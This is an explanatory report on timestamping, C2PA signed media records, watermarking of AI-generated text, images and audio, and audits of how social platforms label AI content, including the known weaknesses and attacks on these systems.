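To make a timestamp, software computes a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of a file. Changing a single pixel in an image produces a different hash. A timestamping service then signs the hash together with the date, or publishes it in a log that many people keep copies of. Anyone who later has the file can compute the hash again and show that this exact file existed by that date. The service never has to see the file, so the method reveals very little about its contents.

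The argument for acting now is that forgery will keep getting easier, and a file can't have been made with a tool invented after the file was timestamped. A court examining a video timestamped in 2026 would therefore have to consider only the forgery methods available by then. Without the timestamp, it would also have to consider every method invented since. One crisis Seger describes is a breakdown of the legal system in which corrupted digital records and unverifiable evidence make it impossible to hold people to account. Reliable dates could also help with testing AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest training a forecasting system on material in chronological order, which requires correct dates, so that a model trained on everything up to 2015 can be tested on its predictions for 2016.

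Timestamping would ideally have started before good fakes existed. They already exist in 2026, so a timestamp from this year doesn't prove that a picture is genuine. Timestamping an old photograph today proves only that it existed by today, although that still rules out forgery by any method developed later. Like a signature, a timestamp also doesn't show that a statement is true.

Digital signatures also become less secure over time. If someone learns to forge signatures made with an old type of key, they may be able to produce a convincing timestamp with a false date. Even widely trusted types of key go out of use, as Chrome's deadline for P-256 shows. A website can get a new certificate, because its certificate only has to work today, but a photograph's timestamp has to hold up for decades. An archive therefore needs to stamp its records again with a newer method before the old one fails,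 and it helps if independent institutions hold copies of the original hashes. This work needs ongoing funding, but it is cheap compared with most of the alternatives and doesn't require anyone to reveal their identity.

### How the case changes with the forecast

Informed people disagree by more than a decade about when AI will be able to do all human work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their most important piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that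 measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI can dramatically speed up its own development without much more computing power and data. In a conversation published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of such a speedup in the next three years at 10% to 20% and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a speedup above 50%. They agreed that society needs a serious plan either way.

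Forecasts can also change faster than infrastructure can. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By November the group had shortened its forecasts again. The forecasts could lengthen next year, so a plan that makes sense for only one date would be unwise.

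Short timelines partly undercut the lead-time argument, because some changes would come too late even if work began now. HTTPS took about five years to go from a minority of web visits to nearly all of them. A signing standard that spread at that speed from now on would not be everywhere until the early 2030s, well after the AI Futures Project expects the most important decisions. If the group is right, the useful measures are ones that a few organisations can carry out in months. Erdil's median forecast leaves time to run trials, discover mistakes and replace a bad standard, so a rushed mandate looks much harder to justify.

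| Measure | If AI outperforms top experts by 2028 | If full automation comes around 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamping archives, court records and news footage | Start at once, most important records first | Start now and renew the stamps as methods age |
| Signed official announcements and rehearsed crisis plans | Feasible within months | Useful in every crisis before then |
| Signatures from ordinary cameras and phones | Too late for full coverage, but some newsrooms could benefit | Time for wide adoption and for correcting the design |
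| AI tools that check claims | Test them now and get officials used to them | Expect better tools, and keep the test results and track records |
| Proof of personhood for everyday accounts | High risk of a hasty, intrusive system | Time for small, voluntary trials |

Timestamps, crisis plans and support for local news are worthwhile on any of these timelines. They would help in an emergency like the Southport riots even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, and a government that regretted them could stop funding them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much preparation sacrifices little if the intelligence explosion never comes, and compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts. The comparison fits timestamps well but fits a compulsory identity check on every account poorly, because people would lose privacy from the first day, whether or not an intelligence explosion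 ever came.

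## How can a photo or video carry a signed record of its origin?

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) bases its signed records on well-established cryptography. Most of the problems come from software that deletes the record before the public sees it, cameras that attackers can make sign fakes, and checking tools that give conflicting results.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

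C2PA uses hashes, the same kind of file fingerprint that timestamping relies on. SHA-256, one of the methods it allows, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Finding a second file that produces the same string should be impossible in practice.

A hash alone won't stop a forger, who can alter the picture, compute a new hash and swap it for the old one. A digital signature prevents the swap. The signer has two keys, which are very large numbers linked mathematically. One, the private key, stays secret, and the signer's device uses it to compute a signature from the data. Anyone can use the other, the public key, to check that the signature fits the data, but not to make a new signature. If a forger changes the data, the old signature no longer fits, and making another requires the private key.

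The viewer still needs to know whose key it is. As with HTTPS, a certification authority issues a certificate, which here names the organisation or product behind the key. Checking software looks for a chain of certificates leading back to an authority on its trust list.

### What a manifest contains

The specification that C2PA publishes divides a manifest into assertions, a claim and a signature. A camera builds one roughly as follows.

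1. It writes the assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time and the place. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds and requires two of them: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash of the file.
2. It lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each, so that nobody can change an assertion without the mismatch showing.
3. It signs the claim with its private key.
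4. It stores all of this in the image file, together with the certificate. If it has an internet connection, it can also get a timestamp from a separate authority.

The hash of the file ties the manifest to one picture. Without it, a forger could copy the manifest from a real photograph and attach it to a fake. The hash has to leave out some parts of the file, such as the space the manifest occupies.

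To check a picture, software computes the hashes again, tests the signature with the public key and follows the certificates back to the trust list. C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if the signature matches and the certificate was in date, and "trusted" only if the certificate also leads back to a listed authority. If forgers issue themselves a certificate in the name of a famous newspaper, a manifest they sign with it can be valid, but it won't be trusted.

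### What a trusted signature proves

If the checking software works properly and only the signer can use the private key, a viewer can learn the following from a trusted manifest.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the picture since the signing? | No, as far as the hash covers the file |
| Has anyone changed the signed record? | No |
| Who signed it? | The holder of a certified key, which is usually a company's camera or program and not a named person |
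| When did they sign it? | No later than the timestamp, if there is one |
| Did AI make or alter it? | The manifest gives only what the signer recorded |
| Does it show what the caption claims? | The manifest can't settle this |

C2PA acknowledges the last limit. Its standard also separates assertions that the signer vouches for from those that the software gathered from elsewhere, so a trusted signature doesn't mean that the signer vouches for everything in the manifest.

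### One photograph, from camera to social media

If the photographer who took the picture of a missile fragment described earlier had used a C2PA camera, the camera would have added the first manifest. If it was offline, it couldn't have gotten a timestamp, and someone would have had to add one before the certificate expired. A picture editor who received the original file could conclude that a camera of that make had signed exactly this picture.

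The editor then crops out an empty stretch of road, which changes the file, so the camera's hash no longer matches it. A program that supports C2PA checks the camera's manifest and stores it inside a new one as an "ingredient". It then records the crop, computes a new hash and signs the result. Viewers can't check the camera's hash themselves, because the original pixels are gone, but they can conclude that someone cropped a photograph whose manifest the editing program had checked. If the camera's manifest includes a thumbnail, they may also be able to see what the crop removed.

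If the editor crops the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the record no longer matches the picture. If someone later opens the picture in a program that supports C2PA and signs it again, they implicitly vouch for the crop.

The record often disappears during publication. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation that was among the first to use C2PA and buys its photo software from outside companies. Its import software at first deleted the manifests, and the organisation had to persuade the vendor to fix this. When its archive moved to a cloud service, staff mistakenly thought the new system was deleting them too. The organisation found that it had to keep testing every step, because any vendor could break the chain of provenance by changing a product.

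As of July 2026, the organisation's publishing system still didn't support C2PA and removed the manifest from each picture before publication. Staff could trace a photograph's history, but readers couldn't check it themselves. Schellmann and colleagues suggest that a well-known national outlet might even weaken its own brand by displaying another badge of trust beside it. Local papers that run national or international news might gain more.

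Uploading a photograph to a social network will probably remove its manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots and most upload routes strip the record. Compressing the picture again also breaks the hash, even if the picture looks the same, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains.

C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the manifest online and use the picture itself to find it. Software can look for a watermark in the picture, or compute a looser fingerprint that stays much the same when someone resizes the picture. These fingerprints match only approximately, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result. An attacker may also be able to craft an image that matches the fingerprint of someone else's picture and so acquires that picture's history.

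A viewer who finds no manifest at this stage can therefore conclude very little.

### Support in cameras, phones and software

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023. Nikon added the standard to its Z6III in August 2025, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone supports it too. Adobe includes it in its Creative Cloud programs, and some AI image generators attach manifests to their output. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, added support for live video and plain text files.

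Some of the gaps in newsroom software are closing. In September 2026, the Norwegian company Fotoware added C2PA support to its archive software, covering files from capture to publication, according to blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026). Publishing systems may take longer. Schellmann and colleagues think most vendors will need to update them.

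The Reference Image mode on Apple's iPhone 18 Pro signs the data at the camera sensor, and Apple's servers then develop the picture and add an Apple signature, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). This puts trust in Apple instead of C2PA, and checking tools may have to support both systems.

Nobuyoshi Kodera (2026), reporting for the Japanese outlet ITmedia on a provenance summit in Tokyo, describes a shift in what people expect of C2PA, from exposing fakes to proving that footage is real. The main example is Ukraine's public broadcaster, which faces AI disinformation in wartime. Proving that footage is real seems a better use of a voluntary signature than exposing fakes.

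### How a fake can get a real signature

Nikon (2025) released its authenticity feature for the Z6III on 27 August 2025. On 4 September the company confirmed a fault, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The photographer Adam Horshack had shown that the camera could sign an image it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports.

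Revoking a certificate helps only if checking software detects the revocation. After Nikon did this, other checking sites still accepted the faked images, according to heise online's *Photo news*. The problem persisted for months. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, show an AI image signed with a Z6III that Adobe's checking tool reported as valid and another tool as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

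Golaszewski and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They found that the standard doesn't require software that verifies files to check for revoked certificates. Attackers can also replace a picture's timestamp undetected, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. C2PA's certification programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products, although C2PA had earlier described it as a way to hold companies accountable, with published security requirements and the option of outside testing.

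Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, while version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

C2PA could fix several of these problems by tightening its rules, but attacks on the camera are harder to prevent. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) showed that a compromised phone could make Google's Pixel camera app sign an AI image as a real photograph, even though the app has the programme's highest security rating.

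A forger may be able to get a fake signed without breaking into anything. The blogger Goedecke points out that someone could photograph an AI image on a screen, though making the result look real would take care. The camera's record could still be correct, because the camera did take that picture. InfoQ reports that developers raised the same objection to Apple's system. Signatures are therefore probably better at stopping casual fakes than at stopping a government or a well-funded criminal.

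People can also make the mistake of doubting a real picture because it has no signature. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust unsigned media begins with "Maybe". The coalition says it doesn't want to create two tiers of media, and that anyone can use the standard without paying royalties. A royalty-free standard may not be enough to prevent two tiers while many freelancers and witnesses still have cameras that don't sign their pictures.

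### Privacy and the safety of sources

A signed record can put journalists and their sources at risk. Schellmann and colleagues warn that a manifest could reveal the location of a reporter or an anonymous source, and that authoritarian governments could track reporters through details of their cameras. In some countries, publishing the full manifest may also break privacy law. Newsrooms that fear surveillance may choose cameras that don't support C2PA, so their photos from the most dangerous places would appear unsigned beside signed ones.

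The coalition replies that its core standard doesn't require anyone's name. In slides from August 2024, C2PA (2024) explained that it had removed references to personal and organisational identity, and that a separate group now handles identity as an optional extension. C2PA also encourages companies to let users choose what the manifest includes. It gives the example of a human rights group that receives signed footage of police violence and removes details about the person who filmed it before using the footage.

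This reply works better for names than for other identifying details. A time, a place and a camera model may be enough to identify the only photographer present.

Letting people remove details later can also weaken the protection against tampering. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS location in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one picture, and a certified checking tool displayed the false location without detecting the change. They recommend handling removals with additional signatures instead.

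There is a similar conflict over checking whether a certificate has been revoked. Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA made this check optional to protect privacy. The permitted method is to ask an authority about one certificate at a time, which can reveal to the authority whose pictures someone is viewing. Downloading the authority's full list of revoked certificates would reveal less, but C2PA forbids this, partly because the lists can be large and slow to download. Golaszewski and colleagues want the check to be compulsory and think the full lists would protect privacy better.

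### Who controls the trust list

The official trust list contains certification authorities, which issue certificates for cameras and programs. It had only 26 certificates when Goedecke wrote about it. A small list is easier to supervise, but it gives a few organisations power over whose pictures count as trusted.

Large technology companies have considerable influence over the coalition. Schellmann and colleagues point out that social media companies on its steering committee have chosen not to keep the metadata in uploaded pictures, although verification experts have long asked them to. The companies could also reduce their support and leave newsrooms with a system that nobody maintains.

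C2PA answers that any organisation running a certification authority can join the list if it meets the published requirements. The steering committee has 11 members, but the coalition includes more than 300 organisations and individuals. All of them can join its technical working group, which decides by consensus. Other bodies can run their own lists, as the news industry's standards body IPTC does, and checking software should let users add signers they trust.

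These safeguards are reasonable, but most people probably won't change a checking tool's settings, so whoever chooses the default list will strongly influence whose pictures get a badge.

### Changing the signature method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the statement doesn't show whether any method C2PA uses is affected. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

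The findings also don't affect the post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had backed the US government's call to move faster.

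C2PA's standard uses two lists to manage changes in signature methods. Software may create new signatures with methods on the "allowed" list, but may use methods on the "deprecated" list only to check old signatures. It must reject any method that is on neither list. In version 2.3, the allowed list contains established methods based on RSA and elliptic curves, and the deprecated list is empty. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature methods, once common software libraries support it reliably. Existing cameras would then need an update to use it.

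C2PA can deprecate a broken method or forbid it, and either choice causes problems for an archive. If C2PA deprecates the method, old photographs that used it still pass the check, but a new forgery with a false date might also pass. Forbidding the method makes the forgery fail, along with every genuine photograph that used it.

A trusted timestamp can distinguish a genuine signature from a forged one by showing that the signature existed before anyone could forge it. C2PA lets an archive add a timestamp later without changing the picture, as long as the signing certificate hasn't expired.

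Archives can miss that deadline. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a C2PA pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed a check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

An archive with signed photographs therefore has good reason to add any missing timestamps now. Since attackers can replace the timestamps inside C2PA files, the archive should also store a dated list of the files' hashes elsewhere.

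## How can AI output be marked so that machines can recognise it?

Software can recognise AI output in three ways. The company that runs an AI system can hide a watermark in each item as the system produces it. It can also keep a log of the output, or of fingerprints computed from it, and search the log later. Finally, a program called a classifier can guess from style whether AI produced an item, without the company's help. Several of the largest AI companies now rely mainly on watermarks, which work better on images, audio and long stretches of ordinary prose than on short or edited text.

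### Green lists

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. Most text watermarks change how the software picks.

The best-known early design is the "green list", which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023.

1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding words to produce numbers that look random but that anyone with the key can reproduce.
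2. It uses these numbers to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The Greek letter γ (gamma) stands for the green share, which is one half in the examples below.
3. It raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount before picking, so green tokens come up more often than they otherwise would.
4. To check a text later, a detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens.

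People writing without the key don't know which words are green, so the green share of their text will be close to γ, as *BiMark* (2025) explains. The detector calculates how far a text departs from that share:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text and G is the number of green ones. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which the count varies by chance.

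If 130 words in a 200-word passage are green, counting each word as one token, the passage has 30 more green words than the 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 7.1, so z is about 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high. A 25-word passage with the same 65% green share has a surplus of 3.75 words and a standard deviation of 2.5, so z is only 1.5. Roughly one unmarked passage in 15 would score at least that high, so a detector can't safely call the text marked. At a 65% share, it takes about 180 words to reach a z of 4, and many social media posts are much shorter.

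A bigger boost to the green words makes short texts easier to detect but lowers their quality. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) points out that with a high enough boost, the model chooses only green words, even where a red one would have been better.

### SynthID-Text and its successors

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, largely avoids this drawback. Anthropic uses a version of it for its Claude models, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) illustrates it with a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model gives "overcast" and "grey" equal probability as the next word. The software draws two candidates at random and uses the key and the preceding words to score each possible word 1 or 0. It then picks the candidate with the higher score, or chooses at random if they tie.

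If the key gives "overcast" the higher score, that word comes out 75% of the time, because "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey". After different preceding words, the key may give "grey" the higher score instead. Averaged over all the scores the key could assign, each word keeps its original 50%. A green list doesn't preserve the original probabilities, because on average it moves some probability from the model's preferred word to less likely ones. The full SynthID-Text method runs several rounds like a knockout tournament, with new scores in each. A detector with the key recalculates the scores and checks whether their average is higher than chance. In the one-round example, marked text would average 0.625 and unmarked text 0.5.

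Google tested whether the watermark affected quality by applying it to some of its Gemini chatbot's responses, and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The method works only when the model has more than one plausible next word. After "2 + 2 =" every candidate is "4", so the key cannot affect the output. Anthropic says that factual passages, computer code and light proofreading therefore carry little of the mark, while a translation carries it throughout because Claude chooses every word.

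A tournament with many rounds can also make the outcome nearly certain once the key and the preceding words are fixed, so that repeated requests get similar answers. OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, limits this by capping how much randomness the watermark may use up. Fan Xiaoli (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* that, in OpenAI's tests, the detector caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and about 80% of 200-token passages, with a target of 1% false alarms. On 2 December, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reported detection rates of 91% to 95% with 0.1% false alarms. The companies tested different models and texts, so the figures don't show which watermark is better.

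### What a small false alarm rate means

Suppose a detector with a 1% false alarm rate checks a million posts, each written by a different person without AI. It will wrongly flag 10,000 of them. If it also checks 10,000 posts from a watermarked chatbot and catches 80% of them, it will flag 8,000 posts correctly and 10,000 wrongly, so most of the people whose posts it flags did not use AI.

A stricter threshold reduces false positives. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag 1,000 of the human posts, and at a z-score threshold of 4 it would flag about 30. But it would also miss most short AI posts, including the 25-word example above. A school checking one essay and a platform checking every post therefore need different thresholds, and neither should treat a flag as proof.

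Checking for several companies' marks makes false alarms more common. Each company has its own key, so a platform would have to run each company's detector. With five independent detectors, each with a 1% false alarm rate, nearly 5% of human posts would set off at least one.

A correct detection can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press officer who drafts a release and asks Claude to tidy or translate it could end up with an AI-marked document. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had a similar worry in 2024 about people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. Anthropic accepts that its detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

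### Logs and style detectors

A company that stores its AI system's output can check a suspicious text against those records without having to alter the output to mark it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes a public version, in which search engines would index the answers of free chatbots. For example, a reader could highlight a claim that ginger cures cancer and see whether the same words appear in a chatbot's records, on a fact-checking site or nowhere else.

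Exact matching fails once someone rewords the text, and the log poses a considerable privacy risk. It would contain only the answers, with personal details removed, but a reader might still work out who asked the questions, as acknowledged in the proposal. Letting users opt out would protect them but leave large gaps in the log.

For pictures, sound and video, companies can store the same kind of loose fingerprint that helps to find a lost manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), concludes that fingerprints can't give high-confidence results. Storing enough material for people to review possible matches is also expensive. The report still recommends fingerprints for investigators working on serious cases.

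Classifiers, which companies such as Pangram sell, can examine text from any source, including systems whose makers refuse to cooperate. They look for habits of phrasing, such as AI models' overuse of the word "quietly", an example Anthropic gives. These habits change with each new model, and the statistician Qi Long told Knowledge at Wharton that AI now imitates human writing too well for traditional tools to keep up.

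A well-designed watermark detector raises false alarms more or less at random, whereas a classifier is most likely to wrongly flag people who naturally write in the style it associates with AI. It may flag the same person repeatedly.

### Images and audio

Image watermarks are more dependable than text watermarks, mainly because an image has room for far more small changes. A 12-megapixel photograph contains 36 million colour values, any of which software can change slightly without a viewer noticing, while a 200-word passage offers at most a couple of hundred word choices.

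To watermark an image, an encoder spreads a faint pattern across it, and a decoder later looks for that pattern. In a common modern design, developers train two neural networks together, one to hide the pattern and one to find it. During training they crop, resize and compress the images, so the networks learn patterns that survive these changes. Audio watermarks work in a similar way. Some alter the spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment, by amounts too small to hear.

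The pattern usually encodes a short identifier, which can point to a fuller record stored elsewhere. Some images have little room for such a pattern. Young and colleagues give the example of pure black-and-white images, for which nobody yet has a robust technique.

### Editing, forgery and open models

Ordinary editing quickly weakens a text watermark. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut textGrain's detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported the same fall.

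The loss is larger than the share of changed words because the detector relies on context. If a watermark uses the four preceding words, one substitution can spoil the check on five words, the new one and the four after it. Changing a tenth of the words at random then disturbs about 41% of the checks, and changing a quarter disturbs about 76%. (OpenAI's design may use a different number of words.) *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a green list that stays the same throughout, so an edit affects only the word it changes. Such a list would probably be easier for outsiders to work out.

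In 2023 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues published a proof that, under certain assumptions, it is impossible to make a strong watermark, meaning one that nobody can remove without making the output noticeably worse. The intuition is that a watermark picks out only some of the good answers to a request. If there are many good answers, and recognising one is easier than writing one, someone can in principle turn a marked answer into an unmarked one that is just as good.

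The proof doesn't establish how much work this takes, and many people who paste a chatbot's answer into a forum won't try. In a more favourable theoretical result, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed a watermark that no practical test can detect without the key, so it can't noticeably harm quality. Their original version worked only if long blocks of the text stayed unchanged.

Young and colleagues report that skilled attackers can remove even the best current image and audio watermarks with little loss of quality. Watermarks are therefore a reasonable way to recognise AI output from people who aren't trying to hide it, but they can't reliably catch a government running a propaganda campaign.

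Watermarks can also be forged. The Federation of American Scientists warns that an attacker can imitate a text watermark to make human writing appear to come from AI. A politician could then offer false proof that an embarrassing memo was machine-made, a technical version of the liar's dividend. Public detectors increase the risk because attackers can use the results to improve their forgeries. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company makes its detector public. But if companies keep detectors private, ordinary readers can't benefit from the marks.

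Output from open-weight models is harder to recognise. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. Green lists and SynthID-Text operate in the software that picks the next token, and a user who controls that software can leave the watermark out. Researchers have trained models to produce watermarked text by themselves, but users can change the weights too. The developer also has no log of what people generate on their own computers. Young and colleagues expect people to create more content on local devices, so the share of AI output that no company can mark may grow.

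### Combining a watermark with a signed record

A signed record can hold a detailed history but often disappears when someone shares the file. A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot but holds much less information. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for using both on images.

Young and colleagues examined how the two methods and fingerprints might work together. They assumed that a company generates a picture on its own secure servers, signs it there, and keeps a copy of the manifest that both the watermark and the fingerprint can lead to. They then listed 60 combinations of results that a checking tool might get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 came down to two situations:

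- The manifest is still attached, its signature is valid and its hash matches the picture.
- The manifest is missing, but the watermark leads to the stored copy, and the hash in that copy matches the picture.

In both cases, the confidence comes from the signature and the hash. The watermark lets the tool recover a lost manifest. If the recovered manifest's hash doesn't match the picture, someone has changed the picture since the company signed it, but the hash alone doesn't show how much.

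Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave the rest to investigators. They are concerned about "reversal" attacks, which make a real picture seem fake or a fake one seem real. For example, an attacker can make a slight AI edit to a genuine picture to discredit all of it, as described earlier. A checker that reads only the watermark helps the attacker, because it reports the whole picture as AI-generated or modified. A better checker would show the original picture and highlight the area that changed.

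Compressing a picture changes its hash, so a tool this cautious would report nothing about many AI pictures on social networks, even when the watermark was still readable. OpenAI's public checker is more permissive. It looks for both the signed record and the watermark, and a sample response in OpenAI's *Content provenance* lists the results separately, with a trusted record found and no watermark. If the checker finds neither, the result is inconclusive. The extra information is probably useful to a journalist, but the stricter rule seems safer for a casual user who sees only the word "AI".

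The results also depend on secure servers. When a phone or laptop creates and signs the content, its owner or an intruder may be able to tamper with the process, as the attacks on cameras showed.

### How far marking had spread by late 2026

Google's SynthID is the closest thing to a shared watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), published in July, lists Apple, ElevenLabs (which makes synthetic voices), Kakao (a South Korean internet company), NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in adopting SynthID. In May, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that SynthID had marked more than 100 billion items, though we can't tell from this total what share of AI content carries a mark.

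OpenAI began adding SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. Meta uses its own mix of signed records and image watermarks, according to InfoQ (2026). In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that asks for two layers of marking, giving companies another reason to combine methods.

Text marking spread later and less evenly. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that watermark text worldwide. On six older ones, changing certain settings can make the mark unreliable. OpenAI announced in October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union within weeks. Elsewhere, business customers who build on OpenAI's models can choose to turn the watermark on (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). The same chatbot may therefore mark its text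 in Dublin but not in London. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

Much AI content still has no mark. *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* notes that plenty of public models don't add one, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* adds that many of their developers have little incentive to start.

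Outsiders also struggle to check whether a company marks its text. OpenAI and Anthropic limit their text detectors to approved users. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried to find Claude's watermark without the key. It used a published test that has a model choose between the same words after many slightly different contexts. If a watermark is present, the context should shift the choice in a consistent direction. Ten versions of the test found no watermark in text from Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked, although the test worked on a small model that Desyatirikov had watermarked.

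A redesigned test found a shift on Fable and none on two Claude models that Anthropic hadn't yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused much more often in some contexts than in others, which broke the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unwatermarked model from another developer also showed an equally large shift. After Anthropic added watermarks to the two comparison models, one of them developed a shift like Fable's, which is decent evidence that the test had detected a watermark. Desyatirikov still left the question open. A regulator checking whether a company watermarks its text will probably need access to that company's detector or key.

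## Do marks survive on platforms, and do labels help the people who see them?

Social networks still delete most signed records from uploaded files, though some hidden watermarks survive. In tests with AI-made files, the share they labelled rose from about a third in autumn 2025 to about three-fifths in September 2026. Labels make people less likely to believe false stories illustrated with AI pictures, but they can also make people doubt true stories with AI pictures and believe false stories with ordinary photographs.

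### The first audits

Researchers audit a platform by making pictures and videos with AI tools, posting them, and recording which ones the platform labels. In autumn 2025 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Only 169, or 33%, were labelled. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own in-app tool.

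The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested eight platforms with a single clip from OpenAI's video app Sora. The file carried Content Credentials that named OpenAI and disclosed the use of generative AI. Every platform removed them. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", and they had to click to open the description to see it. One clip is weak evidence about labelling, which varies from file to file, but decent evidence about the removal of credentials, because all eight platforms did it.

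Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a file got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform.

The standards body IPTC explained much of this inconsistency. An AI tool can record that it made a picture in an ordinary metadata field or inside a C2PA manifest. Meta's tool used the ordinary field, while OpenAI and Google used manifests that followed different versions of the C2PA standard. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary field and LinkedIn only manifests, so LinkedIn detected all the images from Google and OpenAI and none from Meta. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifests. IPTC recommends that AI companies record the information in both places, which would be fairly easy.

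### After the EU's rules began

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a similar test on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's transparency rules began to apply. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, 15 of which carried machine-readable marks. They posted all the files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the videos on YouTube, then checked for labels a day later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

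| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram's labelling appears to have improved between the two tests, although they used different tools and the second was small and relied on a single new account. In September, Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose output it had mostly missed in March. But TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files, although both carried Content Credentials, and Google's Gemini was the only tool whose files every platform labelled.

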